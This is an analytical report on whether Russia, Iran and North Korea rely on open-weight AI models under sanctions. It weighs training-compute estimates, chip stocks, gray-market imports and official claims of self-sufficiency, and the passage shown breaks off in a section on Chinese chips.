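# How far Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on open-weight AI models

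## What the three states lack and what open weights supply

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China have all released such models. Sanctions and export controls restrict what Russia, Iran and North Korea can buy abroad, including the chips other countries use to train their most capable models. All three governments still pursue AI, and analysts disagree about how much they depend on foreign open-weight models to do so. Sanctions achieve less if these states can download free substitutes for what they cannot buy, and limits on open releases achieve little if the states could manage without those models.

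### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. It does this with billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. In *pretraining*, the long and costly first stage, the developer's computers go through an enormous collection of text, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most of the model's general ability, from grammar to programming, comes from pretraining.

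*Fine-tuning* is further, much cheaper training on a smaller set of examples, which adapts the model to a language or task. Makers of recent models also add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. That stage can be expensive too. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers, which doesn't change the weights.

Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A simple rule gives the approximate figure:

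C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor 6 covers a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. Inference needs only the forward pass.

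The usual worked example is Chinchilla, a model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its makers had concluded that a fixed compute budget goes furthest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinchilla sits exactly at that ratio. For a model of its size the rule gives these amounts of work (the fine-tuning and inference rows assume a plausible quantity of text):

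| Stage | Text processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Inference, one answer | 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

If memory were not a constraint, a single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 47 years to do the pretraining, twelve days to do the fine-tuning and about a third of a second to produce the answer. A thousand such chips would finish the pretraining in 17 days. Pretraining is therefore the stage that requires *frontier compute*, meaning enough chips of high enough quality to train a model that matches the best of its time. The largest training runs since 2022 have been far bigger than Chinchilla's.

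A developer with fewer chips cannot easily make up the difference. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute is enough to train a model a tenth as large on a tenth of the text. The Chinchilla paper's formula for prediction error, called the loss, has one term that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as tokens increase, so extra text reduces only the second term and does not close the gap. In the simplest fit in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 12 percent, though small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

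The rule gives a minimum for the compute a project needs, because it leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and reinforcement learning. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models, N is the number of parameters used per token.

### What sanctions withhold

Restrictions on AI can cover buying chips, renting them through cloud services, and holding accounts with companies that run *closed models*, whose developers keep the weights and let others use the models only through a service. Russia, Iran and North Korea face different combinations of these restrictions, which were introduced at different times.

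After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it lost access to Nvidia's chips, Microsoft and Oracle suspended operations there, and Russian users lost ChatGPT and Western cloud services, according to *The Kremlin*, a survey of Russian AI by the Indian think tank Gateway House. By June 2024 US export controls were so broad that even kitchen sinks needed a license, according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Throws “Kitchen Sink” Export Controls at Russia*. Chips still reached Russia. *New US Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia Target Foreign Financial Institutions* reports that in the same month the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), penalized many firms in China and elsewhere for diverting chips and electronics to Russia or evading sanctions.

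The rules on services came later and have more gaps. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) bars IT consultancy and design services, but it bars cloud and support services only for software that manages businesses or designs and manufactures goods. Kelley Drye's *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia* lists exceptions, including services to US-owned firms in Russia. The European Union went further in its 19th sanctions package of October 2025. Since 25 November 2025, EU providers may not give the Russian government or Russian entities access to AI models, to platforms for training, fine-tuning or inference, or to high-performance computing, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025).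 The EU was still expanding its sanctions a year later. It listed another 101 entities on 16 November 2026, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), and a week after that Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026) reported a further proposal. The United States eased some measures in 2026, but the relief described in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia partially lifts ban on diesel exports after Trump-Putin deal* concerned oil and diesel.

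Iran has been isolated for longer. A general US embargo has covered goods, technology and services, including chips and cloud computing, since 1995, and in 2018 President Trump reimposed the sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. When an Iranian official announced the country's first GPU data center for 2025, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics could not establish which chips it might use, and noted that Iran has long smuggled in computing equipment. In June 2026, four months into Iran's war with the United States and Israel, a memorandum between Washington and Tehran offered an end to all US and UN sanctions if a final agreement followed, according to Mondaq's *US Provides Temporary Iran Sanctions Relief*. The trade license issued under it covered oil and petrochemicals, and the US Treasury revoked it from 7 July, according to *US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026), a report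 by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Restrictions on both research and trade have since tightened. In August OFAC suspended its permissions for certain educational activities and academic exchanges, as Libnanews' *Sanktionen gegen Iran* reports. On 10 September it adopted a presumption that it will refuse Iran-related license applications, according to Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026). In November the US and Iranian governments were still far from a settlement.

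North Korea faces the widest ban on hardware. The UN Security Council has sanctioned the country since 2006, and its Resolution 2397 of December 2017 forbids all states to supply it with industrial machinery and electrical equipment, categories that include computers and chips. US rules separately bar almost all exports and services. Enforcement of the UN sanctions is less certain because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's monitoring panel in March 2024. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024), a survey based on scientific journals and state media, argues that sanctions may obstruct purchases of hardware, but AI is largely software, and software and know-how can cross a border without any shipment. This also applies to Russia and Iran. Kim named international conferences and cloud computing as channels that need particular attention.

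US developers of closed models set their own restrictions in addition to these laws. Firms based in Russia, Iran and North Korea were already barred from Anthropic's commercial services before September 2025, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies anywhere that are controlled by owners from unsupported regions, because some firms from those regions had been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, and its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that anyone who connects from elsewhere may lose their account. To enforce such rules, a company has to be able to tell who its customers are.

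### What a developer hands over with the weights

Each of these restrictions applies to a dealing between two parties: someone ships a chip, rents out a server or opens an account. A person who downloads published weights may never deal with the developer at all, and copies travel from one user to the next. (Whether sanctions law reaches a free download is a separate legal question.)

Anyone who downloads the weights of a model like Chinchilla gets the result of 5.9 × 10²³ operations of pretraining without performing any of them. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the compute used in training, as *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. A developer who expects many users has reason to train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens takes as much training compute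 as Chinchilla but a tenth of the compute for each answer. A state short of chips gains more from that kind of release than from a larger model that it struggles to run.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. They can fine-tune the model for Persian or Korean, or train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. They can also start a much longer training run from the published weights instead of random numbers, which is called *initialization from existing weights*. The resulting model may have a new name and differ considerably from the original, even though much of its ability still comes from the first developer's pretraining. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require the weights, so it can also be done with closed models.

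The third benefit is privacy. A *local model* runs on the user's own machines, so its developer sees none of the requests and has no account to suspend. Once copies are in circulation, no one can recall them.

Open weights supply only part of what an AI industry needs. The recipient still needs chips and electricity for inference, and serving a whole country takes more of both than serving one office. It also needs skilled staff, although fine-tuning a model takes less skill than building one. Most developers do not release their training data, so the recipient cannot repeat the pretraining or fully check what went into it. The model's knowledge stops where its training text ended, and downloading it gives no right to later versions, whose weights the developer may keep closed.

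### Use, dependence and advanced AI

People who argue about sanctioned states and open weights often conflate three questions: whether a state *uses* open-weight models, whether it *depends* on them, and whether they give it *advanced AI*. Here, a state depends on open-weight models if, without them, it would lose some capability, or gain it much later or at much higher cost. Advanced AI means systems close to the best of their time.

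Using open weights, depending on them and having advanced AI are three different things, as a hypothetical case shows. A national railway answers passengers' questions with an open-weight model of 7 billion parameters, which its engineers fine-tuned on timetables and the local language. The railway does not depend on open weights, because a company in the capital sells its own model that would do the job nearly as well for about the same price. The railway also lacks advanced AI, because its model is far worse than the best ones. If the company did not exist, and the engineers had tried to train a model themselves and given up, the railway would depend on open weights, though its AI would be no more advanced.

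The three questions also need different evidence. A technical paper, a file of model settings or an official's remark can establish use. Dependence is harder to establish because it requires estimating whether the state would otherwise have trained a model, stolen one, paid for a foreign service through an intermediary, or gone without. Dependence also varies by capability, so a state may need open weights for a chatbot but not for facial recognition. Judging whether the AI is advanced means comparing the system, as the state actually runs it, with frontier models from the same date.

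Dependence can also be hidden. If a domestic company built its "own" model from foreign weights without disclosing it, a railway that switched to that model from a foreign one could announce that it had stopped using foreign AI and still depend on it as much as before.

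## Four views of how far these states depend on open weights

Analysts, companies and officials hold four main views of how far these states depend on open weights. Some regard open-weight models as the main source of advanced AI for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Others expect these states to get comparable models anyway, by stealing them, using closed services or accepting help from China. A third group, skeptical of both views, thinks free weights change little because these countries lack chips, skilled people and sound institutions. Officials in Moscow and Tehran claim that their countries already build what they need. Hardly any of these people discuss all three states together, and many were arguing about something else, such as trade with China or Russia's stagnant economy.

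### Open weights as the main supply

Some of the argument that Russia depends on open-weight models comes from Russian experts who welcome that dependence. The Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow foreign-policy forum close to the Kremlin, wrote a joint report on Eurasia with the Beijing Club for International Dialogue, which Russian media covered around 1 December 2026. According to Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026), the two clubs point out that Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM have open weights, which makes them especially attractive to a country that has long been short of computing power. The clubs also think Russia could get more out of its few chips by learning from Chinese companies, which have responded to US limits on Nvidia's best chips by running generative AI on a mixture of hardware. In return, Russian developers could help Chinese AI products enter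 the markets of other post-Soviet states.

The clubs are promoting a partnership between Russia and China. Vedomosti's *Сотрудничество России и Китая может стать примером по «сшиванию» Евразии* (2026) describes their report as a path to a new Eurasian order in which the two countries play the key practical role. Their experts therefore have a reason to praise Chinese models, but no obvious reason to invent a Russian shortage of computing power, so their admission of one is somewhat credible. Other Russians share their enthusiasm for Chinese models. At a 2026 Valdai forum on China and Russia, Anna Sytnik of St. Petersburg State University said that small businesses wanted to cooperate with China partly because of open-source models such as DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *《环球时报》英文版报道2026年瓦尔代中俄论坛*. Global Village Space's *China is Russia’s ‘most powerful strategic partner’* reports that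 Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, told students in Beijing that DeepSeek had broken a technological monopoly.

Researchers at George Washington University present the same trend as a warning to the U.S. government in The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. They argue that Russian companies can fine-tune existing models on small clusters of GPUs but cannot train large models from scratch. The companies therefore adapt Chinese models, and Russia's dependence moves from the United States to China without shrinking. The main example is T-Bank, a large private bank with its own AI center, which built its T-Pro models on successive versions of Qwen. The bank says this cost up to 90 percent less than training from scratch. A saving that large is enough to make the bank dependent on open weights for that product even if it could have afforded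 to train its own model. However, the researchers don't estimate how many chips Russian companies hold, so their claim that none of them can train large models from scratch remains an assertion.

The Russia Program recommends that the United States release more open models for Russian civilian developers to keep some influence over them. But Washington had leverage in 2022 because Microsoft, Oracle and SAP could withdraw, which a supplier of open weights can't do. Such a supplier can still shape technical habits, train its own values into the model, or withhold the next version. A state that depends on open weights therefore depends more on new releases than on the models it already has.

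Foreign open-weight models are common on Russian business clouds. On Yandex's AI platform for businesses, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which draws on the business daily Kommersant. Foreign open-weight models therefore processed at least 42 percent of tokens on a platform run by one of Russia's two main model developers. On a rival platform, MWS Cloud, customers used Chinese models 11 times as much in those six months as in all of 2025. The figures come from the companies themselves, cover only business cloud customers, and measure use rather than dependence. Customers chose the Chinese models because they were cheaper and easier to pay for, which suggests that many could have used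 a domestic model at a higher price.

The argument about Iran concerns secrecy more than cost. In March 2026, days after the war with the United States and Israel began, Leeron Walter of the data-protection company Teramind explained why Iranian hackers would prefer local models. She said that Iran cannot easily get access to US models and that a commercial service can monitor its users, whereas a downloaded model has "no kill switch, no logging, and no terms of service". Goldman (2026), in *Iran has the intent—and increasingly the tools—for AI-powered cyberattacks*, quotes her predicting that Iran "will lean into" such models. The forecast is plausible, but it comes from someone who sells protection against such threats, and it doesn't establish which models Iranian hackers use.

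The case for North Korea is even more speculative. A month after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China’s DeepSeek AI model* presented R1 as a way for Pyongyang to develop its own model. North Korea has studied military uses of AI, such as wargaming, for decades, so the demand exists. But the opportunity alone does not show that North Korea has the chips and staff to take it.

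For open weights to be the main supply of *advanced* AI, the released models must also stay close to the frontier. They were close in August 2026. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* describes Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals of the top US systems. By late November there were signs of a slowdown. BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026) reports that tighter US chip controls and stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation had made progress harder for Chinese developers, though Russian businesses that use Chinese models did not consider this critical.

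### Comparable AI by other routes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from America's adversaries. His essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* accompanied Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and responded to people who wanted American models closed to keep them from China. He wrote that the adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies do little to make theft difficult. He concluded that if models were closed, a few large companies and the adversaries would have the best AI, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out.

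The thumb drive is hardly an exaggeration. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running it is harder, because holding the weights alone takes at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A thief is therefore in much the same position as someone who downloads a model, and still needs the chips to run it. Zuckerberg was also writing about China, which has large AI companies of its own. His argument extends to Russia, Iran or North Korea only if their own spies could break into a leading developer, or if China would share what it stole.

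His later statements complicate the argument. In July 2025 he warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI became more powerful (Fortune, 2025). But on 10 August 2026 Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and it plans to publish the weights of its most advanced model. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg claimed that competitors copy innovations within months. He opposed restricting foreign open models, saying this would leave people with worse AI, and defended distillation on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe.

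But in the same essay, he praised export controls on chips for slowing foreign developers and called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If chip controls slow China, they should slow Russia, Iran and North Korea even more, since a state that lacks the chips to train with an innovation can't copy it within months. And if two months matter that much, withholding weights is useful even when an adversary eventually gets them.

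*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out the underlying reasoning more carefully. It proposes judging open models by their *marginal risk*, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already pose. The analyst first identifies a specific threat, then assesses how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defenses handle it. Only then does the analyst look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. The paper reviews earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, and finds most of it too incomplete to show how large the marginal risk is.

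Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester told Goldman, for example, that Google has reported Iranian hackers using its closed model Gemini to make phishing messages (which trick people into revealing information) more convincing. For that task, open weights add little to what Iran could already do, but they do add privacy, since Google could not have watched the hackers use a local model.

Supporters of open release often compare AI to encryption. *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, notes that the US government published its Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, and that cryptography has been broadly open since then even though adversaries can use it too. The comparison works for ideas that competent engineers can reproduce from a description, but less well for weights, because someone who reads about a model still has to pay for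 the pretraining.

China could also supply these states directly. Vedomosti's *Какой искусственный интеллект Китай подает миру* (2026) reports that Russia was among 29 states that signed an agreement in July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hosts and promotes as a way to help members develop their own technology. Mail.ru's *Участники WAIC отметили динамику российско-китайского диалога* quotes Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, which is both the biggest bank in Russia and one of its main AI developers. He said cooperation with China had produced joint degree programs and products. The article also reports that the two sides plan joint laboratories. Bob Kolasky of the supply-chain company Exiger told Goldman that China could give Iran more help with AI if it decided to back Iran's military aims more closely.

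None of this shows that China would replace public releases with private deliveries. President Xi Jinping called for open source at the July conference, so the help China currently offers includes the open models whose importance is in dispute. The Russia Program reports that the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong declined to manufacture Russian processors because they feared US sanctions. A Chinese company with Western customers might also hesitate to give Russia or Iran a closed model, although weights are easier to deliver in secret than chips.

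### Chips, people and institutions as the real limit

Aleksei Kiselev, an economist, blames Russia's weakness in AI on the way the country is governed. He never mentions open weights in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in July, but his argument implies that they could not help much. He draws on the American historian Loren Graham, who observed at a forum in St. Petersburg in 2016 that Russia had repeatedly invented new technologies and then failed to turn them into businesses. Graham blamed Russia's weak property rights and its lack of political competition and independent courts.

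Kiselev supports this with the fates of individual companies. VK, Russia's main social network, lost more than 80 percent of its share value in five years despite state support and little competition. Businesses that Russian founders built abroad, such as Nebius, have done much better. Nebius, a Dutch company, won a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev thinks no firm based in Russia could have won it, because of sanctions and because global companies don't want Russian state agencies looking at their clients' data. Iran's technology sector boomed in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out, but then members of the elite seized the successful companies and many founders gave up.

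China doesn't fit this argument well. Kiselev writes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he also names DeepSeek as a company that is transforming the world economy. Evidently a country with bad institutions can still build good models if it has enough money, engineers and chips. His examples also concern companies that need investors and customers, whereas a military unit or intelligence service can run a downloaded model without either. Poor institutions could even increase dependence on open weights, because a country that can't build good models has more reason to download them.

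Vedyakhin's experience as a supplier is more relevant to what happens after a download. He told Reuters in June 2026 that Sberbank's partners abroad could download its GigaChat model themselves but lacked the specialists to configure and train it so that it wouldn't produce content their governments disliked. Kohanets's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”* quotes him as saying that turning the raw product into what a country needs is "a major IT project in itself". Sberbank sells that service, so Vedyakhin has a reason to stress the difficulty. He was also describing customers in the Global South who want a censored national chatbot, whereas programmers who want help with code can use a downloaded model as it is.

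Shortages of data and computing power are easier to measure than the rest of the case. In November 2026, researchers at ITMO University in St. Petersburg reported on a study of 16 Russian models and 12 benchmarks that also included interviews with 14 people in the industry. According to Inc. Russia, they concluded that Russian developers could lose their competitiveness because they have too little good data and too few advanced chips. The Russian-language internet is 10 to 20 times smaller than the worldwide body of text, and much of it is duplicated or of poor quality.

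These shortages mainly limit training a model from scratch. Running and adapting an existing model takes fewer chips and people, so showing that open releases change little would require evidence that Russia, Iran and North Korea lack even those. North Korea may lack them while Russia has them.

### Self-sufficiency

In late May 2026 Putin said Russia was one of three countries able to develop their own AI models for sensitive uses such as government and defense, Kohanets reports. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, told a Russian-Chinese media forum in November that both countries had extensive experience of building sovereign language models suited to their traditional values, according to Prime's *Россия и Китай имеют большой опыт развития языковых моделей, заявил Шадаев* (2026). Values are central to the official case for Russian models. Putin told a Sberbank conference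 that month that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users, and he called for Russian models trained on reliable Russian data, ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports.

Sberbank has products to support the claim. Vedyakhin says the largest version of GigaChat has more than 700 billion parameters. The bank has also released its Kandinsky 5.0 image and video models for free, which the Firstpost opinion piece *Russia’s uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* takes as a sign that a supposedly isolated country intends to set standards for others. Inc. Russia reports that in an ITMO study, domestic models held the top six places in early 2026 on a test of 14,000 questions about Russia. But that test mostly covers local knowledge and gives little information about programming, mathematics or science. Publishing a model also doesn't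 prove that the company did the pretraining itself.

Some Russians close to the state make more modest claims about Russian AI. Timofei Bordachev, the Valdai Club's program director, said in April 2026 that Russia does not compete head-on with the United States and China but offers solutions in particular areas, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта роль России в гонке за ИИ* (2026). Vedyakhin conceded that the sovereign models Sberbank builds for other countries would at first be slower, and in some areas less intelligent, than DeepSeek's or Anthropic's models. The state oil company Rosneft said it was technically unfeasible to require that only Russian companies develop and train AI models, because the country lacked the computing infrastructure and enough relevant data in Russian, ČT24 reports.

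Russia's AI law of July 2026 provides for both sovereign and national models. Developers of a *sovereign model* must be able to reproduce the whole technology, while a *national model* may include foreign components under open licenses. An official who praises Russia's "own" models could mean either kind, but only a sovereign model would amount to self-sufficiency.

Iran's claim is similarly ambiguous. When the government presented a prototype of its national AI platform in March 2025, Vice-President Hossein Afshin said that sanctions no longer mattered because "Iran has already obtained this technology". Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute that took part, said the platform used no foreign company's API (a connection for sending requests to an outside service) and would keep working if the internet went down, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform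 prototype* (2025). All of this would also be true of a platform that ran a foreign open-weight model on Iranian servers. At the same event, Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif University of Technology in the project, admitted that Iran lagged behind other countries in its region.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about whether any of the three states could pretrain an advanced model with the chips, data and staff it can get. If Russia can, Putin's claim is at least possible, and T-Bank's use of Qwen looks like a way to save money. Otherwise, the next question is where the models Russia calls its own came from. The same reasoning applies to Iran's national platform and to whatever North Korea has built.

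It also matters which models soldiers, intelligence services and hackers use. If they mostly run local models, that would support Walter's prediction about Iran, while regular use of closed services would suggest that they have alternatives. The quality of those alternatives depends on whether theft, distillation or disguised accounts can reliably provide comparable models, which Zuckerberg's argument from espionage requires.

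Kiselev's and Vedyakhin's arguments depend on what each state can do with a model after downloading it. If a state's engineers can adapt a strong model to their needs and run it for many users, free weights are still useful despite weak institutions and a shortage of specialists. The remaining question is how quickly each state would fall behind if developers stopped releasing new models.

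## Whether Russia, Iran and North Korea could train advanced models themselves

Russia probably has enough chips to pretrain a model comparable to the best open-weight models of late 2024, but almost certainly not enough for a training run as large as those behind today's leading models. It is unclear whether Iran could manage even the smaller run, because little data on its hardware is public. North Korea is very unlikely to be able to.

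### Two training runs as a yardstick

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, gives a rough idea of how much hardware a strong open-weight model needs. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the US export rules for China at the time. Two thousand of these chips would need about 58 days. DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and trial runs, so a team that had never built a model of this kind would need more chip-hours.

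Frontier training runs are far larger than DeepSeek's. As of September 2025, the research institute Epoch AI's highest published estimate for any run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same 2,000 chips would take about 24 years to perform that many operations at the speed of DeepSeek's run. Epoch AI's estimate is more than a year old and developers seldom disclose their training compute, so the best models of late 2026 may well have needed more.

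How much each run would cost a sanctioned state depends on the price of chips. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article for the independent Russian outlet The Bell, Mironenko puts the price of an advanced GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, before the extra cost of getting it into Russia. The table uses that range and assumes each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

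| | DeepSeek V3 | Epoch's largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Time on 2,000 chips | 58 days | 24 years |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | about 1,200 | about 176,000 |
| Price of those chips | $35–46 million | $5.3–7.0 billion |
| Power | 1.6 megawatts | 250 megawatts |

Servers, networks and buildings would add to the price, but all three governments could pay for the smaller run and find the electricity for it. They would struggle to get 1,200 good chips into one place and to find people who know how to use them together. The larger run would also strain a state's budget and power supply.

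### Russia's stock of chips

No reliable count of Russia's AI chips is public, so the estimates here use disclosures from before the 2022 invasion. In November 2021 Yandex's three supercomputers held 3,776 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H800. Sberbank's newest machine had more than 700. If an A100 sustains about 100 trillion operations a second, a third of its peak, Yandex's largest machine, with 1,592 chips, would take about 240 days to do as much computation as training DeepSeek V3 required. All three machines together would take about 100 days if linking them didn't slow them down, which is an optimistic assumption. Some of those chips have surely failed, and Yandex needs the rest for its search engine and other products.

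Russian buyers have added to that stock. In CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026), the server maker Yadro estimates that they spent about 60 billion rubles (roughly $790 million) on AI servers in 2025, while its competitor Fplus estimates 30 to 40 billion. If they had spent all of that on chips at $40,000 each, they would have bought 10,000 to 20,000. The real number of top-class chips must be lower, because a server also contains processors, memory and networking equipment, and Russian buyers pay a markup. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 GPUs in 2024, according to RFE/RL (2025).

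These purchases are also spread among many owners. Fplus estimates that the state sector accounted for 50 to 60 percent of them, and private IT companies for only 5 to 10 percent. Many of the cards are also modest. According to a news summary of Kiselev's essay, the most widely used GPU among surveyed Russian companies is Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Such a card can run a small model, but thousands of them scattered across offices cannot replace a training cluster.

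All the AI servers that Russian companies assemble use foreign GPUs, according to Stanislav Ezhov of the software maker Astra Group, as reported by CNews. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian server whose makers advertise a "sovereign architecture" because it fits more accelerators onto a board than standard Western designs. The accelerators all come from the gray market, meaning resellers who act without the manufacturer's consent. In October 2026, a government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in the certified systems that run critical infrastructure because there are no Russian GPUs, CNews reported.

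Russia has little prospect of making its own AI chips soon. After 1991, many important Soviet microelectronics plants were in newly independent countries such as Ukraine and Belarus, and The Russia Program cites estimates that the industry was 10 to 15 years behind the West. The gap has since grown. Russia aims to make chips with 65-nanometer features by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. In January 2026 Sberbank paid 27 billion rubles ($356 million) for 41.9 percent of Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, but Element's products are for weapons and industry. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the Russian designer Baikal plans to launch AI accelerators in 2029 or 2030, but that their design already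 trails Nvidia's current products. Baikal would also need a factory to make them, and Chinese manufacturers have already turned Russian customers away.

### The collapse in gray-market imports

Resellers kept Russian companies supplied with GPU servers for several years, but gray-market shipments fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Delivery times grew from two months to six, and only about 9 percent of Russian organizations have the infrastructure they need for AI. bne IntelliNews reports the same fall in shipments and credits the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, while CNews credits a source called Kodik. Both reports may rest on a single original count. CNews got its figures from Oberon, a hardware supplier that is seeking new sources for its customers and so benefits if they worry about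 shortages.

A typical training server holds eight GPUs, so importing a few dozen servers would bring in only a few hundred chips, fewer than a training run like DeepSeek V3's requires. However, a count of imported servers may miss GPUs that are imported separately and installed in machines assembled in Russia. That could explain why the server market was worth tens of billions of rubles in 2025 even as imports of complete servers collapsed.

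Spending figures can also rise during a shortage. In February 2026 CNews relayed a Moscow State University expert's forecast that the market could grow by 25 to 40 percent a year if GPU supplies and funding held up. The manufacturer Kraftway expected memory prices to make its servers an average of 170 percent more expensive to produce by August than in 2025. If other manufacturers' costs rose as much, the market could grow by 40 percent in rubles while the number of servers sold fell by about half.

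The trade was already fragile in early 2025. RFE/RL reported then that companies in China and India worried about being sanctioned themselves, and that intermediaries in countries such as Kazakhstan could not get chips quickly or in large numbers. Nvidia does not honor the warranty on chips that reach Russia this way, so each chip that fails reduces Russia's stock.

### Nvidia's ability to locate and block chips

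Nvidia appears to be unable to block chips in Russia, though bne IntelliNews claims it can. The publication's other claim, that Nvidia can use network delays to tell which country a chip is working in, is partly true. Both claims seem to refer to Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that Nvidia announced in December 2025. A data center's operator installs the software, which sends readings from the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. It can estimate a chip's location from the time signals take to travel across the network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

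NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Its monitoring software cannot disable a chip or change how it works, and operators can decline to install it, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A Russian company with gray-market chips has good reason to decline. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that the software supports only Hopper and later generations. That excludes the A100s that Yandex and Sberbank bought before the war.

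Nvidia has more influence over the places where Russians might try to buy or rent chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States must install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement or announced penalties for ignoring it. The measures are mainly meant to stop chips from being diverted to China, but a cloud company that has to keep track of its chips is also a less useful source for Russia.

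### The queue for Chinese chips

China is the obvious alternative supplier of chips. During Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, Reuters reported. He didn't name a chip or a quantity. His deputy Vedyakhin later declined to discuss the talks because they were commercial negotiations, according to UNITED24 Media.

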